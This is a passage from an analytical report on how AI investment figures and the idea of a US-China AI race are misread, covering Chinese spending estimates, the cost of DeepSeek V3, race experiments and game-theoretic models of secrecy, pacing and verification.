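The last figure is about 1 per cent of the first, or less. Acharya and Arnold thought even this was probably too high, because they had made generous assumptions at each step. The targets also included private investors' money.

### Private money counted as state money

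In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that "total spending for artificial intelligence systems in China" was $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not claim that the Chinese government would spend it, and she published no method. The next year an opinion article in The Hill set her $70 billion beside the $4 billion that the Pentagon reportedly planned to spend on AI research in fiscal 2020, which made China appear to be ahead by more than 17 to 1.

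Acharya and Arnold trace this comparison in a footnote. Their upper limit for Chinese military AI research in 2018 was $2.7 billion, about two-thirds of the Pentagon's $4 billion. But the Pentagon's figure for fiscal 2019 was about $1.4 billion, and by that measure China could have been spending nearly twice as much. Neither ratio is close to 17 to 1.

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, counted only announced Chinese AI spending that was comparable with American figures. Out of billions of dollars in announcements, they found only $138 million, according to CSET. Acharya and Arnold's estimate for civilian AI research alone was higher, at $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion, because it included spending that nobody had announced as AI. The $138 million is therefore better evidence that few Chinese figures are comparable with American ones than that China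 spends little.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In late December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its V3 language model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek said this figure covered only the official training, not earlier research and experiments. On its 2,048 chips, the run would have lasted about 57 days.

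The figure is plausible for that run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU hours for a model like V3, close to what DeepSeek reported. But the same calculation gives a cost of only $2.9 million, because it assumes a price of about $1.16 an hour. Hours are therefore a more reliable basis for comparison than dollars.

Many readers took the $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that this was a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. When V3 appeared, the programmer Simon Willison made a fairer comparison using chip hours. Meta had used 30.84 million chip hours for its Llama 3.1 405B model, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek. At $2 an hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million. DeepSeek's efficiency was still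 impressive, but the gap was much smaller than the claimed factor of 50.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the full cost. Heise's *DeepSeek* concluded that $5.6 million was probably a small part of it. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That figure is too high for V3 alone, because a company also uses its servers to train other models and answer customers' questions. Even careful critics could overlook DeepSeek's own explanation. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* had to add a note that its complaint was about the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had stated what the figure left out.

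The figure has since appeared in advice for governments. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for states deciding whether to develop their own models, includes a table that lists V3's cost as $5.576 million. The table does specify that the $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, covers a single stage of training. A ministry that budgeted from the V3 entry might have only enough money for the final two months of a project, without covering the earlier research.

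The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle tried to avoid this problem with its open model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the elapsed time, about 56 days on 1,024 chips, because the developers thought a single dollar figure was less representative. The guide for governments nevertheless gives a cost of about $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, an updated version. That is what 56 days on 1,024 chips would cost at $2 per chip per hour, so somebody seems to have converted the time back into a price.

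### Which figures changed decisions

A politician may quote a figure because it changed her mind or because it supports what she already wanted. The order of events sometimes shows which. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later argued that R1 showed the president had been right. But Trump had made the decision before most people heard of R1, so R1 is very unlikely to have caused it.

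In July 2023, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. If he meant military AI, CSET's estimates for 2020 don't support him, because they put the Chinese military's spending at no more than about twice the American figure. Transformer notes that the Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Wang's claim can't explain that increase, because the Pentagon had sent Congress its 2024 request four months before he testified.

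DeepSeek's $5.6 million is the figure most likely to have influenced investors. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors worried that good models might need far fewer chips. The figure was at most part of the cause, because it had been public for a month, while R1 was a week old and DeepSeek's app had just become very popular. The scare had little lasting effect on investment. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

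Some of the most ambitious proposals were not based on any investment figure. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies, but did not estimate the cost. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report and found that it mentioned AGI only where it recommended the American programme. The commission described China's work on AI in general, but offered no evidence of a Chinese AGI programme and no estimate of what one might cost.

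Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, according to Transformer, and Palantir sells AI to the Pentagon. That is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make his claim false. Sam Altman of OpenAI had made a similar claim in 2017, when he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

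American beliefs about China have clearly influenced policy in other ways. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration introduced broad export controls in October 2022, and at least one official involved had worked for the commission. The influence seems to have come from general beliefs about China's ambitions and the importance of chips. No single budget figure was decisive, so correcting one would probably not have changed the policy.

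### How Chinese writers read American budgets

Outsiders have less evidence about how China reads other countries' AI investment figures. China's 2017 AI plan says that "the world's major developed countries" were making AI a major strategy and issuing plans for it. Chinese officials were evidently watching foreign governments, but the plan cites strategies rather than budgets. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 study of Chinese military writing, Elsa Kania found that PLA strategists followed the Pentagon's AI initiatives closely and worried about falling behind.

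American figures are easy to misread. The Pentagon reportedly planned to spend $4 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, and the request for 2021 was $800 million, which looks like an 80 per cent cut in one year. More likely, the two figures cover different things.

The best-documented Chinese reaction was to American actions rather than to American budgets. Chan argues that the export controls, together with earlier restrictions on Huawei, led China's leaders to prioritize building the whole chip supply chain at home. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 per cent of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent of the market before 2023. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, so the controls, which stopped it from buying the best chips, accelerated an existing policy.

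### Experiments and games

Experiments can test reactions to a rival more directly than history can. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies in a two-player race. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

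The player who went furthest won a prize of 100 units of the game's currency, or half of it in a tie. But a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

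The main analysis covers 338 players and 2,888 decisions. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, and the data supported neither of the main ones. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their attitudes to risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, did choose unsafe development more often. (One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

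The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after the predictions had failed. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.34, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 57 per cent. The rival's last move had a larger effect. If a player had just chosen safe development but the rival had not, a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe choice would rise to about 65 per cent.

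The effect of falling behind disappeared when players had just made an unsafe choice themselves, and it was not statistically significant when averaged over all situations. In the preregistered type of regression, neither the player's position nor the rival's last move was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The paper's title is therefore stronger than the evidence, though the results suggest that people tend to copy a rival's risky choices.

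Players in this race could always see their rival's previous choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The experiment therefore tests how people react to being behind, but can't show how they react when they don't know whether they are behind. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency as one way to reduce the pressure, but their players already had it, and could copy unsafe choices only because they saw them. Hiding the rival's progress from half the pairs would make the experiment a much better test of disclosure. It would still involve strangers playing for small sums, whereas a defence ministry makes its choices over years and has to persuade a legislature.

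Experienced players in a more realistic game also behaved competitively. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. Three people who ran the games between 2020 and 2024 reported that teams stole AI models or technical secrets in most games and often deceived each other, even after agreeing to slow down. Teams often reached very powerful AI at about the same time, and the side that seemed to be losing often used military force to stop the other from deploying it.

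Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think that people with only public information were likely to have a limited or mistaken picture of AI development. But these are organisers' impressions, formed without a comparison group, and the game starts from conditions that resemble a race. It can suggest how a race might go wrong once governments believe they are in one, but it is poor evidence that they are in one now.

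Survey experiments show how voters might react. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans were significantly more willing to support developing autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and showed some of them short texts about an AI arms race with China. Respondents weakly agreed both with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China, and the texts did little to change their views. Neither experiment compared the effects of correct and exaggerated spending figures.

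### Is there a race?

Some researchers think the larger mistake is believing there is a race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that an AI lead can't last because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Competitors still learned that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. If each American advance helps China catch up, the United States gains less from racing ahead than it seems to. Arbel and Tokson also think that believing in a race can start one, because each country sees the other's higher investment as proof that the race is real.

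They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. They think AI is different because it depends less on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. A lead might also last if AI systems could rapidly improve themselves, though they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this.

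Chan has a narrower objection, which he also made in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. He accepts that the two countries compete, but thinks China's government cares less about reaching AGI than about efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in robots and other machines. Transformer points out that China's AI Plus policy does not mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. On this view, American officials who compare the two countries' spending on huge models are judging them by a goal that Beijing is not really pursuing.

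Others think the greater danger is complacency. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, argued that the United States must keep "a decisive lead in the AI race", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. At the same hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs a Washington think tank, told the committee that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher". Neither remark is evidence of what China is doing. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* makes a better case for caution. It argues that the true state of the competition tends to stay hidden until some event reveals it, because neither government has a reason to disclose its progress or problems.

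DeepSeek's models were such an event, and they support both sides. They showed that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models with far fewer chips, so anyone who judged China by its spending would have underestimated it, and still would. Forecasts put Chinese technology companies' capital spending in 2026 at about a fifth of the American level, but Chan told Congress in April that China's best models were only "several months or more" behind. But R1 also showed how quickly a lead can shrink, which is why Arbel and Tokson think the race is not worth running.

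The two sides are partly answering different questions. China's government may have no AGI programme while Chinese companies stay close behind American ones. Both countries may also be racing when neither should. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the two countries to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Even if each city knew exactly how fast the other was pulling, it would still not know what was inside.

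Race talk plausibly makes the race worse, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, a China researcher, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account of one meeting, and it doesn't show that any Chinese budget rose as a result.

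## What formal models say about secrecy and openness in a race

In a formal model, researchers can compare secrecy with openness by changing what the rivals know and keeping everything else the same. The earlier cases don't allow that comparison, because nobody can rerun the missile gap with an honest Soviet count, and the players in the online race experiment could always see each other's progress. Most of the models below measure the chance that a state or company in a hurry neglects safety and causes a disaster that hurts everyone, rather than how much money is wasted.

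### Capability, safety, enmity and decisiveness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues later adapted the model to a race between two states and added an element of luck.

Each state starts with a capability, which measures how good it is at developing the technology. This is a number between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely. Each state then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the technology works as intended if that state wins and uses it. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level.

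Enmity, also between 0 and 1, is how much a state minds its rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus enmity if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Its expected payoff is therefore:

own chance of winning × own safety + (1 − enmity) × rival's chance of winning × rival's safety

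Suppose enmity is 0.9, the rival's safety level is 0.5, and a state with a safety level of 0.8 has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50. If cutting its safety level to 0.7 raises its chance of winning to 70 per cent, its expected payoff rises slightly, to 0.505, and the chance of a disaster rises from 32 to 36 per cent.

How much a cut in safety improves the chance of winning depends on decisiveness, *m*:

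chance of winning = exp(*m* × own performance) ÷ [exp(*m* × own performance) + exp(*m* × rival's performance)]

A state that leads by 0.1 in performance has a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 88 per cent when it is 20. In Armstrong and colleagues' original version, decisiveness is infinite, so the better performer always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as researchers learn what the technology requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and extra effort might have achieved nothing. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what they had to build, and the United States then greatly increased its spending on the bomb.

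### What the rivals know

The models compare three situations. With unknown information, neither state knows even its own capability. With private information, each knows only its own, and with public information, each knows both capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought the first situation was close to AI research at the time, because organisations knew what resources and knowledge they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

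Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race is always at least as safe when states don't know their own capability (unknown information) as when each knows only its own (private information). A state that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety to improve its odds, whereas one that knows nothing about its capability already has an even chance of winning.

Whether public information is safer than private information depends on decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with capabilities from 0 to 1.44 and enmity of 0.9. Public information was safer when decisiveness was below about 6 and riskier when it was above that. As decisiveness approached zero, every state chose full safety, because cutting corners gained them nothing.

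Public information can make states more or less careful. If they learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little hope of overtaking, and the leader can be careful and still expect to win. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. Decisiveness matters most in close races. When two states perform equally well, a performance gain of 0.02 adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of winning at a decisiveness of 20, but only 3 points at 6 and half a point at 1. As decisiveness falls, close rivals become much more careful if information is public, but adjust less if it is private because they don't know that they are close.

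The switch at 6 is specific to this simulation and would move if capabilities varied more or enmity were lower. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure in a real race.

### When the better performer always wins

The results are easiest to work out when decisiveness is infinite. Start with public information. To overtake, the laggard must choose a safety level that is lower than the leader's by more than the gap in capability. If the leader's safety level is *S*, the laggard can win and receive just under *S* − gap, or stay behind and receive (1 − enmity) × *S*. Staying behind is at least as good if enmity × *S* is no larger than the gap. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the laggard to overtake:

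leader's safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can be completely safe. One that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and if the teams are tied, the winner takes no precautions.

With private information a state can't respond to the gap, so it considers what a tiny cut in safety, *t*, would do on average. The cut makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway. This costs it *t* × capability ÷ maximum, because capability ÷ maximum is its chance of being the stronger state. But the cut also lets it beat some rivals that are slightly stronger. When both states follow the same rule, this raises its chance of winning by *t* × (1 + enmity) ÷ (enmity × maximum), and winning is worth enmity × safety more than losing to such a rival. The cost and the gain are equal when:

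own safety = own capability ÷ (1 + enmity), up to a maximum of 1

A strong state is therefore careful under private information even if its rival is just as strong. If the information were public, it would know the rival's strength and cut corners.

Now suppose that capabilities run from 0 to 2 and enmity is 0.9. Under private information, the winner takes risks only if its capability is below 1.9, which means that both states' capabilities must be below 1.9. In that case the stronger state's capability averages two-thirds of 1.9, so its safety level averages two-thirds and the risk of disaster is one-third:

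private risk = (1.9 ÷ 2)² × 1/3 ≈ 0.30

Under public information, the leader takes risks whenever the gap is below 0.9, and small gaps are more likely than large ones. Averaging the risk, 1 − gap ÷ 0.9, over all such gaps gives:

public risk = enmity ÷ maximum − enmity² ÷ (3 × maximum²) = 0.45 − 0.0675 ≈ 0.38

In this example, both states choose full safety under unknown information, and the risk of disaster is zero. The table gives the risk for other maximum capabilities, with enmity still at 0.9.

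| Maximum capability | Unknown information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

All the risks fall as the maximum capability rises, because capability then matters more and cutting corners matters less. The risk falls faster when information is private than when it is public. Armstrong and colleagues explain that private information is dangerous only if every competitor is weak, while public information is dangerous whenever the two most capable competitors are close, which is much more likely.

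Emery-Xu and colleagues print a formula for the maximum capability above which public information is the riskier of the two, but it seems to contain a misprint. Setting the two risks equal gives this condition, for maximum capabilities of at least 1 + enmity:

maximum capability > [(1 + enmity)² + enmity²] ÷ (3 × enmity)

The printed formula for the threshold cubes (1 + enmity) instead of squaring it. With enmity of 0.9, this gives a threshold of 2.84, so public information should be safer when the maximum is 2. But at that maximum the risk is 0.38 with public information and 0.30 with private information. Squaring gives a threshold of 1.64. The formula applies only from 1.9 upwards in this case, so public information is riskier throughout that range. Below 1.9, the private risk follows a different expression, and the two risks cross at a maximum of about 1.44.

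That is also the maximum in the simulation where public information becomes riskier than private information once decisiveness exceeds 6, so both risks approach 0.49 as decisiveness grows without limit. The difference between them shrinks again in extremely decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues marked the crossing on the chart in an earlier version of their paper.

Openness can become more dangerous when more states compete. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, the risk under public information rises from 12 per cent with two competitors to 27 per cent with five, because the top two are more likely to be close in capability. Under private information, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

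Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. The Soviet Union's open launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the space race was close, and the United States hurried its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. They present South Africa's secret bomb as the opposite case, in which hiding a capability avoided a race. These cases are consistent with the model but don't test it, because other explanations also fit.

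### Restraint when rivals see each other late

In these models, each side chooses its safety level once. In a long race, rivals can also use information about each other to decide how to respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two AI companies would hold back without a government forcing them to.

In their model, published in September, each company can develop at any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, full speed. Safety research advances at a constant speed between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both companies' capabilities stay within the level that safety research can handle. If either company exceeds that level, a disaster may happen at any moment, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

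Both companies can avoid the danger by advancing only as fast as safety research does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Each is tempted to go faster, but may hold back because it expects its rival would notice and start racing too.

The companies' internal models are more advanced than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag before a new capability becomes visible and begins to produce profits and risks. A company that breaks the pace can use the lag to build up a lead its rival doesn't know about:

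hidden lead = lag × (1 − safe speed)

If the safe speed is half of full speed and the rival takes six months to detect cheating, the cheat gains a lead equal to three months' work at full speed. The rival can race once it finds out, but it can't erase that lead.

The following example uses the profit and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a safe speed of 0.5, and a constant disaster rate of 0.75 while capability is above the safe level. By their formulas, pacing is worth 0.400 to each company. Cheating is worth 0.364 if the rival sees it at once and 0.444 if the rival never does. Cheating and pacing are worth the same if the rival sees the cheating after about 0.27 units of time, so pacing can last only if the lag is shorter than that. The unit of time is arbitrary, so this lag can't be converted into months for real companies.

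Transparency makes a difference only when the danger is moderate. In the same example, if the disaster rate is below 0.5, the companies won't pace themselves however quickly they see each other's progress. If it is 1 or more, pacing is possible with any lag. Transparency can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing by both companies remains an equilibrium (a situation in which neither gains by changing its behaviour alone) at every lag and every level of danger.

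An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), suggests that a partial improvement in transparency can do harm. In this model, a company that stops developing can't start again, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay tends to be long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain.

The companies may also distrust each other. In one of the paper's examples, each believes there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. With an average delay of 3 units of time, both can still stop immediately. If the average delay falls to 1 unit, this equilibrium disappears and they race until disaster. Each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, because the proof would come fairly soon. With a delay of half a unit, stopping becomes worthwhile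 again, because a willing rival would follow almost at once.

### Warnings that spur a rival

A company may also reveal its progress while trying to make the world safer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious weaknesses in widely used software, and began helping defenders fix them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this case to introduce a model of what a competitor learns from such a warning. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous one in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

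In Ding's model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning proves only that the danger is real, but advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, so a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research.

Suppose that 60 per cent of laboratories with such evidence are advanced (*q* = 0.6), and that a rival gains by accelerating if it thinks the laboratory is more than 40 per cent likely to be advanced (*u* = 0.4). If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. Publishing a warning brings a benefit of 1, minus the cost of preparing it, which varies from case to case.

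If every laboratory with evidence published it, the rival would put the chance at 60 per cent and always accelerate. But advanced laboratories would then often stay silent, because they have more to lose. Most warnings would come from less advanced laboratories, and accelerating would no longer pay. In equilibrium the rival accelerates after only some warnings:

share of warnings that cause acceleration = benefit ÷ [larger loss + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (larger loss − smaller loss) ÷ (*q* − *u*)]

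= 1 ÷ [2 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 ÷ 0.2] = 1 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 36 per cent

At that rate, an advanced laboratory publishes if preparing the warning costs less than about 0.29, and a less advanced one publishes if it costs less than about 0.64. Exactly 40 per cent of warnings then come from advanced laboratories, which leaves the rival indifferent between accelerating and not. The same numbers also allow an equilibrium in which nobody publishes, because every laboratory expects the rival to accelerate. Ding shows that a standard restriction on what the rival may infer from an unexpected warning rules out this second equilibrium.

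If a subsidy doubles the benefit of publishing to 2, laboratories publish twice as many warnings and the rival accelerates after 71 per cent of them, so acceleration becomes four times as common. But the share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at 40 per cent, so an analyst who studied only the published warnings would see no change except that there were more of them.

In the model, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk if a laboratory's only reward for warning others is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. The laboratory then publishes only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Large outside rewards can reverse this result. A confidential channel to defenders can help. In Ding's numerical example, adding one cuts the share of public warnings that cause acceleration from 61 to 8 per cent.

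### Why the answers differ

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that states receive information before making a single, final choice. A state that learns it is in a close race can't offer to slow down if its rival does the same, so it can use the information only to compete. In the model with a lag, each company can respond to what it sees the other do, and that prospect makes restraint worthwhile. In Ding's model, the laboratory discloses once and can't respond to its rival's move. A leak or a parade that reveals a capability once probably has effects closer to those in the one-choice models. Regular disclosure by both sides is closer to the model with a lag, in which restraint can last.

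The models also differ in what competitors can see. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, they see the exact gap in capability, which can be reassuring or alarming. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they see whether the other side is keeping to a pace, which mainly helps to expose cheating. In Ding's model, the rival learns of a danger and has to guess at the progress behind it.

The third difference is whether the trailing competitor can still catch up. Ding assumes it can. If the leader were too far ahead to catch, news of its progress would discourage the rival instead of spurring it on. Similarly, a large gap makes the race less intense in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

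However, the effect of a large gap may depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can use a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a larger gap makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous. Proof that a rival is far ahead might therefore persuade a moderately hostile state to give up but make a bitter enemy desperate.

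In AI, laggards have often caught up quickly. If Chan is right that the best Chinese models are not far behind the American ones, publishing exact capabilities would reveal a close race, which is dangerous if the race is also decisive. But it may not be decisive, because a lead of a few months may matter very little. People who disagree about whether the AI race has a finish line are disagreeing about what these models call decisiveness.

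### From companies to states

The models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Ding are about companies. Fudenberg and Koh think theirs might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but that would require several things to be true.

For both governments to hold back, a disaster would have to be terrible for both countries. If one government expected an accident to stay within the other's borders, it would have less reason to hold back. Each government would also need enough control over its companies to slow them down, and to speed them up again if the other side cheated.

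Both governments would also have to be able to respond quickly. A company can move chips and engineers to a new project within days, whereas by December 2026 Congress had provided none of the money in the Pentagon's big April request for AI and autonomy. A government that sees cheating at once but needs a year to respond gives the cheater almost as much time as one that finds out a year late. Governments can partly avoid this delay by keeping money or computers in reserve.

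Ding's model applies only if three other conditions hold. A rival government would have to believe the warning, which is harder when the evidence is secret or comes from an enemy. It would also need the means to accelerate. A government that already uses every advanced chip it can get may be alarmed by a warning but unable to accelerate much. Finally, the country that gives the warning must benefit when others act on it, for example because its own hospitals and banks run the same vulnerable software.

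States can also sabotage a rival's data centre or go to war, which these companies can't. The models of preventive attack discussed earlier reach different conclusions about openness partly because they include the option to attack.

### When states reveal only their spending

In all these models, rivals learn about capability or progress, or at least get a clue to it, whereas a published AI budget reveals only spending, which is an input.

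One way to apply the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues is to treat a state's capability as what its budget would normally buy, plus luck that neither side can observe. Publishing budgets is then like having public information in a less decisive race, because the state with the larger budget may well turn out to be less capable. In their simulation, a decisiveness of 6 corresponds to luck with a standard deviation of about 0.21 for each state, or 15 per cent of the range of capabilities. If budgets predict capability less accurately than that, the model supports publishing them. DeepSeek's success with far fewer chips than its American competitors suggests that budgets are indeed less accurate than that.

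This result is fairly hopeful for budget transparency, but it depends on the doubtful assumption that governments know no more about their own capabilities than their budgets reveal. Real governments know more because they can test what they have built. A published budget would then only narrow a rival's guesses about those capabilities, and none of the models covers that situation.

Misread budgets could also remove the reassurance that public information sometimes brings. Suppose the better performer always wins, enmity is 0.9 and the leader is ahead by 0.9. The leader then has no need to take any risk. But if both sides mistake a contract ceiling for actual spending and believe the gap is only 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.33 and accepts a 67 per cent chance of disaster.

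Emery-Xu and colleagues also treat budgets as fixed, arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to increase military spending very much. This is questionable for AI, given how much the Pentagon's funding request for its drone group grew in a single year. Because their model covers only how states divide a given effort between speed and safety, it can't show whether seeing a rival's budget would lead a planner to request a larger or smaller one, which is the central question about disclosing national AI investment.

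Ding cites a 2025 economics paper by Baik and Kim that models two competing companies deciding in advance whether to disclose what they invest in research. Both commit to disclosing it. Such companies compete for customers and don't fear each other's weapons, so the result only weakly supports openness between armed rivals.

Even an accurate figure for total AI investment doesn't show how the money is divided between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that split limited resources between the two. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it may raise or lower the chance that AGI causes a disaster, depending on whether the companies can expect to gain from achieving AGI or are racing even though they expect to lose by it. A planner who learned that a rival's AI budget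 had doubled could reasonably expect faster progress but wouldn't know whether the rival had become more or less careful.

Published budgets could still help rivals keep to an agreed pace. A state that cheats by secretly building data centres has to pay for them, and the spending may show up in a budget well before the new capability appears in public. That would shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model and reduce the hidden lead. But a budget wouldn't expose a state that got ahead by finding a better algorithm.

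## Agreements to exchange and check information

Rivals that agree to limit their AI programmes, or just to report on them, need some way to check each other. Even a state that means to keep its word may have good reason to refuse the checks, because they can reveal its military weaknesses. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit arms. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no forbidden weapons also see its layout, its defences and whatever else is there, so an inspection thorough enough to reassure them may also show them how to attack.

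### Transparency against security

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state promises not to arm and the other rewards it with concessions. The first state keeps its promise if:

chance that cheating comes to light × value of the rewards it would lose ≥ expected gain from arming − cost of arming

Suppose a secret programme costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, which would be worth 30. Cheating then has an expected profit of 5. If exposure would forfeit rewards worth 10, the chance of exposure must be at least 50 per cent to deter cheating. The model assumes that a successful programme always becomes known, which provides 20 of those 50 percentage points. Monitors must therefore catch at least 37.5 per cent of the attempts that have not succeeded. If success were worth 45, they would have to catch at least 75 per cent.

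That is the minimum amount of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because the monitors must not learn so much that their own government would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. If they learn that much once they can catch 60 per cent of attempts to cheat, the first deal is possible and the second is not. Without such a maximum, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

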